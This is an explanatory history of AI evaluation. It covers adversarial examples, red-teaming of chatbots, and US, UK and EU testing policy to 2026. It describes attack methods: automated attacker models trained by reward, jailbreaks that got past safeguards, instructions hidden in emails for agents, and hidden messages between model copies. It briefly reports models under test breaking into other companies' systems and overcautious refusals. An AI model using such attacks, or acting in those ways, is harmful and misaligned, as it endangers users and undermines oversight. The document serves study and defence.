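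BIG-bench, from 2022, took its name from Turing's imitation game, and *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains* (2023) gives the full name as the "Beyond-the-Imitation Game Benchmark". Turing's interrogator can ask about anything but has to rely on an impression. BIG-bench's builders tried to get the same breadth by combining many separate tests. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), 450 authors from 132 institutions contributed 204 tasks, from physics and biology to logic puzzles and tests of social bias, and human experts attempted the tasks for comparison.

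The best models soon beat the average human rater on 65% of BIG-Bench tasks, according to *A Survey on In-context Learning* (2023). Researchers then selected 23 tasks that no model had yet mastered and called them BIG-Bench Hard. By 2025 the best models were scoring over 90% on those, and *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (Kazemi, Fatemi et al., 2025) replaced each one with a harder task. The paper also reported flaws in the old tasks. Eight of the 23 offered only two possible answers. In a task about naming shapes from drawing instructions, the answer was "triangle" whenever there were three commands of a certain type, so a model could answer correctly without working out the shape.

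Kazemi and colleagues kept revising the new tasks to make them harder until two reference models both scored below 70%. Lengthening the true-or-false logic problems had no effect, because one model solved them with a line of code. The best model of early 2025 averaged 44.8% on the finished benchmark, measured by harmonic mean, which low scores on individual tasks pull down sharply. Researchers still build benchmarks this way, and models score low on each new one at first partly because its builders have removed the tasks that current models can do.

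### Changes that people cannot see

A test set is usually a sample of ordinary cases, and the score is an average over them. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues from Google, Facebook and two universities reported that image classifiers with excellent average scores failed on images almost identical to ones they got right. They called these images adversarial examples.

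They looked for the smallest change to a picture that would make a network give a particular wrong answer. The picture *x* is a list of pixel values between 0 and 1, and *f*(*x*) is the network's label for it. For a wrong label *l*, the task is to find the smallest change *r* such that *f*(*x* + *r*) = *l* and every pixel value in *x* + *r* stays between 0 and 1. The exact answer is generally too hard to compute, so they used an approximate search.

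The search succeeded with every network and picture tested. AlexNet recognised all the originals in one set of randomly chosen photographs but labelled every altered version an ostrich. The average change for a sample of 64 pictures was about 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1, and a person comparing the two versions would have trouble seeing any difference.

Random noise did much less harm than deliberate changes. One network for reading handwritten digits misread 1.64% of its test images. Deliberate changes averaging 0.058 per pixel were enough to make it misread every image in its training set. Random noise of strength 0.1, nearly twice as large, caused no errors, and noise of strength 0.3 caused an error rate of 5%. In another demonstration, the noise was so heavy that a person could hardly read the digits, yet a network still read half of them correctly.

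Szegedy and colleagues suggested that adversarial examples lie in small "pockets" among the possible images, which random sampling would rarely hit. An ordinary test set can miss rare failures for the same reason. If one input in a million makes a system fail, a test of 10,000 randomly chosen inputs has only about a 1% chance of including such an input. Shieber's statistical defence of the Turing test doesn't solve this problem, because his sampling argument is about estimating how often a machine replies sensibly, not finding its rare failures.

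Researchers still don't fully understand why such small changes work. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy argued in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) that networks behave too much like linear functions, which multiply each input by a weight and add up the results. Suppose a picture has 784 pixels and the weights are all the same size, though some are positive and some negative. If someone shifts every pixel by one tiny step in whichever direction raises the total, the effects add up to 784 steps. If the directions are random, most of the effects cancel and the total typically moves by about √784, or 28, steps. The chosen change therefore moves the total about 28 times as far as random noise of the same strength, and this advantage grows with the number of pixels.

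Adversarial examples also worked on networks other than the one they were made for, including networks trained on entirely different images. In a comparison of six digit-reading networks, images made to fool one network caused errors in another between 2% and 87% of the time. An attacker can therefore sometimes use a substitute network to make adversarial examples, without access to the system under attack.

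Szegedy and colleagues tried the obvious remedy in 2013, adding adversarial examples to the training data. One small network trained this way had an error rate below 1.2% on ordinary test digits, compared with 1.6% for a similar network trained by a standard method. Adversarial training was still the most prominent kind of defence when *Towards Robustness of Neural Networks* (2021) reported that researchers agreed on neither an explanation for adversarial examples nor a solution. Work on the problem continues, with papers such as *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026).

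### A sentence that should make no difference

Text is harder to alter invisibly, because changing a single word can change the meaning. In *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* (2017), Robin Jia and Percy Liang avoided this problem by adding a sentence to the text and leaving the original wording unchanged.

Jia and Liang used SQuAD, a benchmark of roughly 108,000 questions about Wikipedia paragraphs, which systems answer by copying words from the paragraph. The best system had an F1 score of 84.7%, compared with 91.2% for humans. Jia and Liang added a grammatical sentence to each paragraph that resembled the question but did not answer it or contradict the correct answer. In their example, a system wrongly answered a question about a Super Bowl quarterback after they added a sentence about a different quarterback in the invented "Champ Bowl". The average F1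 score of sixteen published systems fell from 75% to 36%.

The image classifiers were too sensitive to changes that should not have mattered. The reading systems had the opposite weakness, since they treated a sentence that shared words with the question as though it answered the question. *Did the Model Understand the Question?* (2018) supports this account with an analysis of how one leading system handled 100 of the altered paragraphs. The trick tended to work when the added sentence changed an important word from the question that the system had largely ignored. It tended to fail when the system relied heavily on a word that the added sentence lacked.

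The 75% score may have been a fair guide to how these systems handled honest encyclopaedia articles, since Wikipedia paragraphs do not normally end with misleading sentences. But the score had also encouraged the stronger claim that the systems could understand a paragraph, and a person who understood the paragraph would not have changed their answer because of the added sentence. The score is also a poor guide wherever someone gains from misleading the system, as when attackers hide instructions in emails and web pages for AI agents to read. Testers now routinely give language models deliberately misleading inputs.

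### Attackers who know the defence

After 2013, researchers published many defences against adversarial images and often reported that known attacks no longer worked. In 2018, Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner re-examined nine defences from papers that a leading machine-learning conference had accepted that year. They broke six completely and a seventh partially.

The seven defences shared a weakness: they made the network's gradient useless or misleading. The gradient shows how the output would shift if each pixel changed slightly, and many attacks use it to find the most damaging changes. Without a reliable gradient, standard attacks failed and the defences looked strong, but the adversarial examples were still there. Athalye and his colleagues studied how each defence worked and adapted their attacks to it. The two defences that did not have this weakness both trained networks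 on adversarial examples, as Szegedy's team had done.

The original tests of the seven defences may have been careful. They used attacks that worked on undefended networks, and the attacks failed. But a failed attack is good evidence for a defence only if the attack would probably have succeeded against a weak defence, and these attacks would have failed either way. Similarly, if the filter on Wren, the hypothetical chatbot, stops every jailbreak on a list from last year, its developer learns only that it stops those jailbreaks. A tester who knows what the filter looks for and has time to try ways around it can learn much more.

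Some real attackers will not know how the filter works, and secrecy may slow others down. But attackers can learn a lot by sending inputs and watching what gets through, and the 2013 experiments had already shown that an attack built on one network can succeed against another. A secret can also leak after the release, when the test results are already public. Researchers now generally expect anyone who proposes a defence to attack it with full knowledge of how it works, and they treat results from standard attacks alone as weak evidence.

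## Red-teaming moves from the military to chatbots, 1960s to 2025

Armed forces tested their plans against mock enemies long before machine-learning researchers began attacking their own defences. In 1812 the Prussian army adopted a tabletop war game in which blue pieces stood for Prussian troops and red pieces for the enemy. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the idea of a "red team" to those colours. The US military took up the term in the 1960s, when red also suited the Soviet Union. A blue team played the United States, and a red team tried to act as the Soviet Union would. In the Pentagon's war games about Vietnam, officials played foreign leaders they knew a lot about, and the red side sometimes had separate teams for China, North Vietnam and the Viet Cong. Planners tend to imagine an enemy who behaves as the plan requires, but a player trying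 to win for the other side has no reason to behave that way.

The National Security Agency brought the practice to computers in the 1980s, with red teams that looked for weaknesses in classified systems. In June 1997 the agency played the attacker in a Defense Department exercise that included mock cyber attacks. Sandia National Laboratories, a US government weapons laboratory, started its own red team in 1996. The team investigated large companies and government agencies. Its leader, Ruth Duggan, says in Sandia's *Keep telling yourself* that it found "specific weaknesses in every system".

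Hackers gradually became respectable too. *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, by Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, describes how some of them pressured companies in the 1990s by publishing flaws, and how the US Senate in 1998 invited a group of hackers to testify about computer security. By the early 2010s Google and Facebook were paying outsiders to report flaws.

### How a red team differs from an audit

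Security firms use these terms loosely, but a guide from Sandia National Laboratories offers workable distinctions. A security audit checks whether systems and policies meet a standard. A penetration test checks whether and how someone can break in. Sandia recommends a red team for custom-built or critical systems whose owners face capable, adaptive adversaries.

At a hospital, for example, an auditor might confirm that the staff change their passwords on schedule. A penetration tester might guess one of the passwords and get into the network. A red team would start by asking who wants the patient records and what that person would try, and might end up calling the help desk to ask for a new password. According to Singh and colleagues, this attention to people and procedures as well as technology separates red-teaming from penetration testing.

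Sandia researchers Wood and Duggan warned that red-teaming "is not an audit" and that people who treat it as one may share less about possible weaknesses. A department that expects a grade has a reason to keep quiet about its problems, but a red team works better when staff talk freely. *Red Teaming of Advanced Information Assurance Concepts*, which covers five of Sandia's assessments, adds in its abstract that the method is especially useful while a system is in development and its designers can easily change it.

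AI companies borrowed the term for a narrower activity. Their red teams mostly type inputs into a finished or nearly finished model and look for bad outputs, which a security professional might consider a penetration test or something less. One practitioner told Singh and colleagues that his job as a red-teamer was to tell organisations they needed a risk assessment, and had never been to attack models.

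### Tay

In 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that posted on Twitter in reply to other users. Some of them set out to make it misbehave, and it sent racist and sexual messages to more than 50,000 followers. Microsoft took it down within 16 hours.

The company said it had prepared for many types of abuse but had made "a critical oversight for this specific attack" (quoted in Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022, *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*). Its preparations covered the kinds of abuse its staff had thought of, but Twitter's users, who far outnumbered the staff, thought of another.

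Software companies were by then used to releasing products early and letting the public report the faults. That was tolerable for a broken button on a web page, but the people who found Tay's fault also exploited it, in public and in Microsoft's name.

### One language model attacks another

Before 2022, researchers mostly relied on people to write hostile test inputs by hand, which is slow and expensive. Perez and colleagues, most of them at the AI company DeepMind, wanted a program to do it. Their target was a chatbot based on Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters (another word for weights), and a second copy of Gopher played the attacker. The method has three steps:

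1. The attacking model generates a question.
2. The target answers it.
3. A classifier, which is a program trained to sort text into categories, estimates the probability that the answer is offensive.

In the first run, the team gave the attacker only the heading of a list of questions to ask someone and let it continue the list. It produced 500,000 different questions, most of them ordinary small talk. The classifier labeled only 2.3% of the questions offensive in themselves, but it labeled the replies to 18,444 of the 500,000 questions, or 3.7%, offensive.

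The team then made the attacker more effective in three ways. First, it added five earlier questions to the attacker's instructions as examples, favouring those that had worked. The chance of choosing a question was proportional to e^(10*r*), where *r* is the classifier's probability that the answer to it was offensive. A question with *r* = 0.9 was therefore about 3,000 times as likely to be chosen as one with *r* = 0.1. Second, the team trained the attacker further on the questions that had succeeded.

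The third was reinforcement learning, in which a model generates text and training adjusts its weights to favour whatever earns a higher reward. The reward here was −log(1 − *r*), where *r* is the classifier's estimate of the probability that the chatbot's answer is offensive. It is about 0.7 when *r* is 50% and 4.6 when *r* is 99%. An attacker trained on this reward alone would keep repeating one successful question, so the team added a penalty for drifting too far from the way the model wrote before this stage of training. With the weakest penalty they tried, more than 40% of the questions drew offensive replies, but 78% contained the word "invisible". The attacker had learned to ask what the chatbot would do if nobody could see it, a question the chatbot answered badly. A slightly stronger penalty produced questions about as varied and effective as those of paid human attackers in an earlier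 study.

A tester therefore has to choose between finding many examples of one failure and finding fewer but more varied failures. The 40% rate was about ten times that of the first run, but the chatbot was no worse. An attack success rate depends as much on the attacker as on the target, which is one reason such rates are hard to compare between studies.

The large number of replies also let the team look for other problems. They counted 1,709 replies that repeated at least 13 consecutive words from the training data. In 821 of these, the passage occurred only once in the data, so even rare text could leak. Of the replies to a further 100,000 questions asking for telephone numbers, 3,206 contained one, and some were real numbers of helplines or private people. Conversations became more offensive as they went on, because one offensive reply made further ones more likely. The team could trace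 some faults to their source. A joke about dyslexic people that the chatbot often told appeared 546 times in its training data, so the developer could remove it before training the next model.

People and programs found different problems. Of the 100 phrases that most often marked a reply as offensive, 37 were missing from the earlier study's conversations with human attackers. Human attackers also learned less about how the chatbot treated polite users, because 36% of their questions were themselves offensive.

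All of these counts of offensive replies depend on the classifier. If it wrongly flags harmless replies, a person can check them and throw them out. The worse error is to miss a harmful reply, because then nobody looks at it. The attacker has blind spots as well, since it rarely asks about subjects that were rare in its own training data. Perez and colleagues say that a run with no failures would be evidence of low risk only on the kinds of question tested. (The figures also suffered in retelling. Frontier Model Forum's *What is Red Teaming?*, an overview from an industry body, says that about 500,000 questions drew offensive responses, but that was the number of questions asked.)

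### Thirty-nine thousand attacks by crowdworkers

Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues at Anthropic still used human attackers in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022). They hired 324 people in the United States through websites for casual work and asked them to make an AI assistant behave badly. The workers made 38,961 attacks, which Anthropic published.

An attack was a conversation on a subject the worker chose, usually lasting one to four exchanges. In each exchange, the assistant offered two replies and the worker picked the more harmful one. At the end, the worker rated the attack from 0 (not successful) to 4 (very successful). The researchers used the choices between replies to train another model to rate how harmless a reply is.

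Workers did not know which assistant they were talking to. There were four types, each in three sizes of 2.7, 13 and 52 billion parameters:

- The plain model had seen one sample conversation, to show it the format.
- The prompted model had seen 14 sample conversations with a helpful, honest and harmless assistant.
- The rejection-sampling model wrote 16 replies, and the worker saw only the two that the scorer rated least harmful.
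- The fourth type had gone through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which here meant training the model to write replies that the scorer rates highly.

In the scorer's ratings, the RLHF models became harder to attack as they grew, while the other three types showed no clear change with size. Anthropic's summary of the study leads with this result, but it is less convincing because the workers' own ratings of their success showed no clear trend with size for any type. The RLHF models had also been trained to get high marks from this kind of scorer, and larger models may simply be better at getting them.

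Rejection sampling gave the most protection, partly because models using it tended to evade questions, which also made them less useful. The 14 sample conversations did not help noticeably. This surprised the team because the same method had made models less toxic in their earlier tests with a fixed list of inputs. They suspected that those inputs were less hostile than a person trying to make the model fail. The seven image defences that Athalye and his colleagues broke in 2018 had also looked good because they had been tested against weaker attacks.

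People also disagreed about whether an attack had succeeded. Three reviewers read 1,000 of the attacks and rated them on the same scale. The researchers measured agreement with the kappa statistic, which is 1 when raters agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than chance. Kappa was 0.32 between the attackers and the reviewers, and rose to 0.49 when the ratings were reduced to success or failure. The highest figure, 0.55, was for the reviewers alone.

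### Red-teaming becomes part of a release

OpenAI began recruiting outside experts to attack GPT-4 in August 2022, about seven months before its release. The Frontier Model Forum counts 41 of them, in fields such as chemistry, nuclear risk, law, education and cybersecurity. They tested early versions, then versions with some safeguards, and OpenAI used each round of results to choose what to test next. For example, when they found that GPT-4 could encode and decode text, OpenAI tested whether one copy of the model could pass hidden messages to another. OpenAI reduced many of the risks the experts found but reported that some remained.

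Microsoft was building GPT-4 into its search engine as Bing Chat. More than 20 of its own specialists first explored the model alone, and more than 50 then attacked the product in weekly rounds. The second group found risks that were not on the first group's list, because putting a model in a search engine creates situations that don't arise when the model is used alone. Microsoft released Bing Chat in February 2023, and that month the *New York Times* columnist Kevin Roose wrote that a conversation with it had left him "deeply unsettled".

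In August 2023, members of the public red-teamed eight language models at the hacker conference DEF CON in Las Vegas. The organisers counted 2,244 participants and more than 17,000 conversations, and Majumdar and colleagues call it the largest AI red-teaming exercise ever. It also taught participants how chatbots fail, which Singh and colleagues consider one of the main uses of such events. They point out, though, that the public could only test systems that companies had already built, and had no say in what to build.

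By then red-teaming was becoming official policy. A US executive order of October 2023 mentioned it eight times and defined it as a structured effort to find flaws in an AI system. Schuett and colleagues surveyed experts from AI companies, universities and civil society in 2023, and 98% agreed that the leading AI companies should hire outside red teams before releasing powerful models.

Two companies later described their methods at length. In *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems*, Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) explain how red-teamers' findings become automated tests. Before OpenAI released the image generator DALL-E 3, red-teamers found prompts that led to misleading or sexual images. GPT-4 then wrote many variations of those prompts, and a classifier checked whether the system refused each one or rewrote it safely. The company could easily rerun the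 test on every later version.

*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) draws on more than 80 operations at Microsoft, which set up an AI red team in 2018. The paper distinguishes red-teaming, which can discover harms nobody has listed, from safety benchmarking, which compares models on harms already defined. In one operation, the team worked out how someone could use a language model connected to speech software to run telephone scams.

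The Microsoft team also found that simple attacks often worked as well as, or better than, mathematical attacks like those used on image classifiers. Sometimes the weakness was in the surrounding software rather than the model. One video application ran an outdated software component that might have let an attacker reach the company's internal systems. Testing the language model alone would not have revealed this.

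Some of their tests involved no attacker. In one, they repeatedly asked an image generator for a picture of a secretary talking to a boss, without specifying either person's sex, to count how often it drew the boss as a man. They also posed as users in distress to see how a chatbot would respond. Bullwinkel and colleagues think it is probably worse for a system to produce harmful content for someone who never asked for it than for someone who worked hard to get it.

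### Who looks, with what, and for how long

The hypothetical chatbot Wren wrote its fake bank email on the third day of testing. If the company had given its red team only two days, it would have reported that nobody had found a way to make Wren write one. Every red-team report depends on choices such as how long to test, and the companies' accounts show how much these choices matter.

The Anthropic crowdworkers never tried to get the models to write harmful code, apparently because it didn't occur to them, although the training data included a good deal of code. Some asked for instructions on making weapons or drugs, but nobody on the project could be sure whether the answers were correct, which made it hard to judge how dangerous they were. Microsoft calls in specialists for such questions because it finds that language models are adequate for judging hate speech but less reliable on medicine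 or weapons. Anthropic's own staff, testing the models informally, found a class of successful attacks that was missing from the crowdworkers' 38,961 attacks.

Ahmad and colleagues compare several stages at which outsiders can test a model. Testing it without safeguards shows what it might be capable of, but the results may be out of date by release, and an early version may perform worse than the final one. Testing the finished product shows how all the safeguards, including account monitoring, work together, but by then the public is using it. In 2023 Anthropic gave biosecurity experts a version of its model without the usual monitoring and taught them how to get past its refusals. Over more than 150 hours, they found that it sometimes gave accurate, detailed, expert-level answers.

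Anthropic paid most of its crowdworkers between $7.50 and $9.50 for five conversations, so faster workers earned more per hour. Some used a template, asking for an insult about one group after another. About 50 workers made roughly 80% of the attacks. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) reports that testers with limited time kept returning to subjects where harmful answers were easy to get, so harder subjects may have gone untested. A task took 30 to 50 minutes at DEF CON and in the crowdworker study, while the experts who tested GPT-4 had months.

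**Instructions.** Anthropic kept its instructions loose to avoid limiting the workers' imagination, and got no code attacks. It could have suggested them, but testers who receive a list of risks tend to find the risks on the list. Ganguli and colleagues admit that they don't know the right balance between open and specific instructions. OpenAI uses open instructions to explore and specific ones when it has a particular danger in mind.

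Program-based attackers remove some of these limits, since a program can keep running without a break and each attempt costs little. Microsoft built one for its own team and made it freely available. The tool helps testers cover more ground and repeat an attack often enough to estimate how frequently it works. But somebody still has to decide what counts as harm, and the programs apply that definition. The classifier that Perez and colleagues used was trained on one collection of offensive conversations, so it could recognise only the kinds of offence in that collection.

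### The charge of security theater

Feffer and colleagues, at Carnegie Mellon University, argued that offering red-teaming as the answer to every worry about AI safety verges on "security theater", a show of protection that mainly reassures the audience. They examined six exercises about which they could find public information:

| System | Tested by | Attackers | Extent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher chatbot | DeepMind | A language model | 500,000 questions in the first run |
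| Claude 1 | Anthropic | Crowdworkers | 38,961 attacks |
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | Outside experts | Six to seven months |
| Bing Chat | Microsoft | Company specialists | Weekly rounds |
| Claude 2 | Anthropic | Biosecurity experts | More than 150 hours |
| Several models | DEF CON | Conference visitors | One task per person |

All six exercises found harmful behaviour, but none led to a decision to withhold the model. The organisers of three exercises published examples of their findings, but only Anthropic released the full set of its crowdworkers' attacks. None gave the complete cost. The companies described various fixes, but Feffer and colleagues often could not tell whether the fixes had worked, because there were no rules for reporting this.

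The exercises varied so much that calling one "red-teaming" gave an outsider almost no idea of what had taken place. The research literature was just as mixed. Of 104 papers that Feffer and colleagues reviewed, 69 dealt only with harms that people define differently, such as hate speech, and 19 only with harms that nearly everyone would condemn, such as leaking private data. Feffer and colleagues thought this emphasis on disputed harms was a poor use of effort. It had also helped make models so cautious that they refused to explain how to buy a can of Coke.

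The fact that no release was stopped is weaker evidence than it seems. Many of the failures could be reduced without cancelling a release, and a red team's purpose is to find problems in time to fix them. The six cases also came from published reports and news stories, and a company that quietly abandoned a model after a bad test might never have published a report. On the other hand, Feffer and colleagues identify a conflict of interest that would also result in no release being stopped. A company's own staff may hesitate to recommend stopping a product, while outsiders who would recommend it usually have no power to stop the product themselves.

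In all six cases, they write, red-teaming revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. But they object to using the term "red-teaming" to settle questions that the tests cannot settle. They propose that organisers answer a list of questions before, during and after an exercise, including which version they tested, which risks they left out, what would count as success and who must fix any problems found. With those answers, a reader could at least work out what was covered by a test that found no problems.

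Red-teamers have mostly accepted the limits of their method. In 2022, two years before the criticism, Perez and colleagues had already called their method "one tool" among many. Anthropic's account for the Frontier Model Forum describes red-teaming as "more art than science". Ahmad and colleagues cite Feffer's paper and agree that red-teaming is no panacea. They add that a result may stop applying once the developer updates the model, and that as models improve, fewer people know enough to judge whether an answer is dangerous.

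Bullwinkel and colleagues go further and say that securing AI systems will never be complete. They cite a theoretical result that if a language model has any chance of producing a certain output, a long enough prompt exists that will elicit it. Training can make such prompts harder to find but cannot eliminate them. They therefore judge a defence by how much it costs to break, and would like that cost to exceed what an attacker could gain. Microsoft tried to raise the cost for its Phi-3 models by attacking and repairing them over several rounds. A red team's report can support a claim about how hard a system is to break, for example that skilled people failed after a month of trying.

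Majumdar and colleagues argue that AI companies start red-teaming too late. They want red teams to question a project from its inception, including whether it needs AI at all. The Sandia researchers had similarly recommended testing a system while its designers could still change it. A team that receives a finished chatbot a few weeks before launch can find faults in it, but is unlikely to persuade the company to build something else.

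Calling red-teaming one tool among several is a weaker answer to the conflict of interest, since the same company may own all the tools. Ahmad and colleagues partly concede this, writing that red-teaming needs thresholds set by outsiders and some way to hold developers accountable for the risks it uncovers.

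## Governments and outside evaluators begin testing models, 2023 to 2026

Before 2023, AI companies mostly decided for themselves who tested a language model before its release and how much of the results to publish. Governments then began to ask for tests, run some of their own and, in Europe, require them by law.

### Promises and an executive order

In July 2023 seven American companies, among them OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made voluntary commitments at the White House, and eight more joined in September. They promised to have their own staff and outsiders test new models before release for dangers such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, and to publish reports on significant new models. The promises covered only models more powerful than the best ones of the time, and no agency had the job of checking whether the companies kept them.

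Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, put some legal force behind red-teaming. It defined red-teaming as a structured search for flaws, "often in a controlled environment and in collaboration with developers". The definition set no minimum for the testers' skill, time or access, so a weekend of adversarial prompting and six months of work by specialists would both have qualified.

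The order's main legal requirement applied to companies that trained a model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. They had to report the model to the federal government and hand over its red-teaming results, which the public had no right to see. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have made these reports quarterly, but it had not finalized the rule when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

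### The first government testers

Britain and the United States each announced a testing institute in November 2023, at the time of the first international summit on AI safety. The American institute was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which, under an earlier name, had picked the recordings for DARPA's speech tests in 1987. Neither institute could order a company to hand over a model, so both relied on agreements with developers.

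For their first joint test, the institutes examined an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release in October 2024. They tested its knowledge of biology, its hacking and programming skills and the strength of its safeguards. The American testers got past the safeguards in most cases with jailbreaks that were already public. The institutes published their report in November and another, on OpenAI's o1, in December. Readers could now compare a company's account of its model with an outside evaluator's, although the company still decided whether to release the model.

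In 2025, the British institute changed its name to the AI Security Institute, and the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The US government described CAISI as the industry's main point of contact for voluntary testing, so it still could not require companies to provide their models.

### Europe makes testing a legal duty

The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, makes the developer responsible for testing. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure. Under Article 55, the developer of such a model must evaluate it with up-to-date methods, and must conduct and document adversarial testing. The developer must also reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

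These duties took effect in August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. The delays the Commission proposed in November 2025 mainly concerned other parts of the Act, such as the rules for hiring software, and did not change this date. Models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission can now fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so.

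"Up-to-date methods" could mean almost anything, so the Commission had experts write a Code of Practice, published in July 2025. Signing it is voluntary, but a company that follows it has a recognised way of showing that it obeys the Act. Signatories agree to look at four dangers in particular:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- help with cyberattacks
- loss of human control over the model
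- harmful manipulation of people on a large scale

The code also addresses several choices that can make a red team's clean result meaningless. Testers should have enough time, with 20 working days as a rough guide for most tests, and should be able to try versions of the model with few safeguards. The company must use independent outside evaluators as well as its own, unless the model is at least as safe as one that has already passed through the process, or the company searched early and found nobody qualified. The second exception could apply often, because few organisations have the skills to test the strongest models.

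Suppose the developer of Wren, the hypothetical chatbot, used 3 × 10^25 operations to train it and has signed the code. The developer would normally have to send a report on Wren's tests to the Commission's AI Office by the time it released Wren in Europe. The public might see a summary. Most of the leading Western developers signed the code, but Meta refused, so it has to show in some other way that it complies with Article 55.

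### California and New York ask for publication

Wren would fall below the threshold in California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026. The law covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations and puts its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. When one of these developers releases a new model, it must publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessment, including the results and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved.

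A developer could lawfully answer "not at all" to the last point. The governor had vetoed a bill in 2024 that would have required yearly outside audits, and the law that eventually passed requires disclosure instead. A developer may also cut trade secrets and security-sensitive details from what it publishes, as long as it describes and justifies the cuts and keeps the full text for five years.

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, after agreeing with legislators to make it similar to California's law. It applies from January 2027, requires developers to report serious safety incidents within 72 hours, and creates an office to oversee them. The two state laws give the public a right to more information about a model's tests than European law does, but European law requires more testing.

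In June 2026, members of both parties in Congress circulated a draft bill that would set federal rules for AI and temporarily override certain state laws, according to the law firm Pillsbury.

### Washington tests for hacking

Federal policy had turned back towards testing by then. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409. According to an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), he had been due to sign a more extensive version on 21 May but rejected it hours beforehand, reportedly after his former AI adviser David Sacks raised concerns.

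The order, printed in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave several agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring how well AI models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer can ask whether a model it is still building qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before other "trusted partners" get the model. The developer can also help choose those partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure.

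The whole process is voluntary, and the order states that nothing in its section on testing authorises compulsory licensing or approval of new models. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) presents the order as the latest of several on AI and cybersecurity. Its benchmarks cover only hacking, so a model could go through the whole process without anyone checking whether it helps people make biological weapons, or whether it behaves well when nobody is attacking it.

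Voluntary programmes can still put pressure on companies. *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* (Hale, 2026) reported in late June that OpenAI, Google and others had submitted their latest models for review, and that the White House was publicly urging Meta to do the same.

The administration finished designing the hacking tests by the order's deadline, just after OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that models under test had broken into other companies' systems. Rozen (2026), in *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*, reported on 3 August that officials planned to discuss the tests with companies that week. The official she quoted did not immediately explain what the tests would measure or how the government would report the results. Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*, stressed that the government was inviting companies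 to take part and could not compel them.

Evaluators have good reason to keep a hacking test secret, since publishing it could give attackers ideas and put the tasks in the next model's training data. NIST has a similar reason to use unpublished data. In July it announced a platform called the AI Technology Evaluation. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) reports that the platform will grade models in selected areas on exclusive data.

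But secrecy also prevents anyone outside the process from finding out whether the NSA's tasks are too easy or its testers elicit a model's abilities poorly. In *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, objects that the NSA both sets the standard and judges which models meet it, with no outside check on either. NIST has only a consulting role, and the order does not mention CAISI, the federal unit with the most experience testing models with their developers.

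The federation proposes handing the assessment to government-funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory. They already have secure buildings and technical staff, and they don't depend on money from AI developers. Federal agencies would still make the final decision. The federation concedes that an extra assessor would take time and money but considers both manageable. It is less clear how freely these centres would criticise the NSA, because the agency belongs to the Defense Department, which would choose the assessors and already has contracts with them.

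### Who gets to test first

In September 2026 the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to Britain's AI Security Institute until US agencies had reviewed them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) quotes the explanation "Because they're American companies". According to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), the reason was security, as the administration wanted to protect American systems before the companies shared the models with partners. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) notes that this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model to the institute.

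The administration soon changed its mind, according to the Daily Telegraph. *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), published by the Straits Times on 12 October, reports that developers could again give the British institute early access without displeasing the White House. Neither the companies nor the president's representatives immediately commented.

The administration's security worry was reasonable, since anyone with a model that finds unknown software flaws could use it against American networks. A short delay would also have done little harm if the British had still received the models before release. But the episode exposed a weakness of testing by agreement, because a request from another government was enough to put the British institute's access in doubt after it had spent almost three years building its staff and methods.

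### Proposals to make outside testing compulsory

On 29 September, a few days after reports of that request, six AI companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump on what he calls "super intelligence". Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards among the accord's terms. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the audits are to be both internal and external, and that the White House was considering whether to make the accord binding. Basu (2026) was less impressed, and in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

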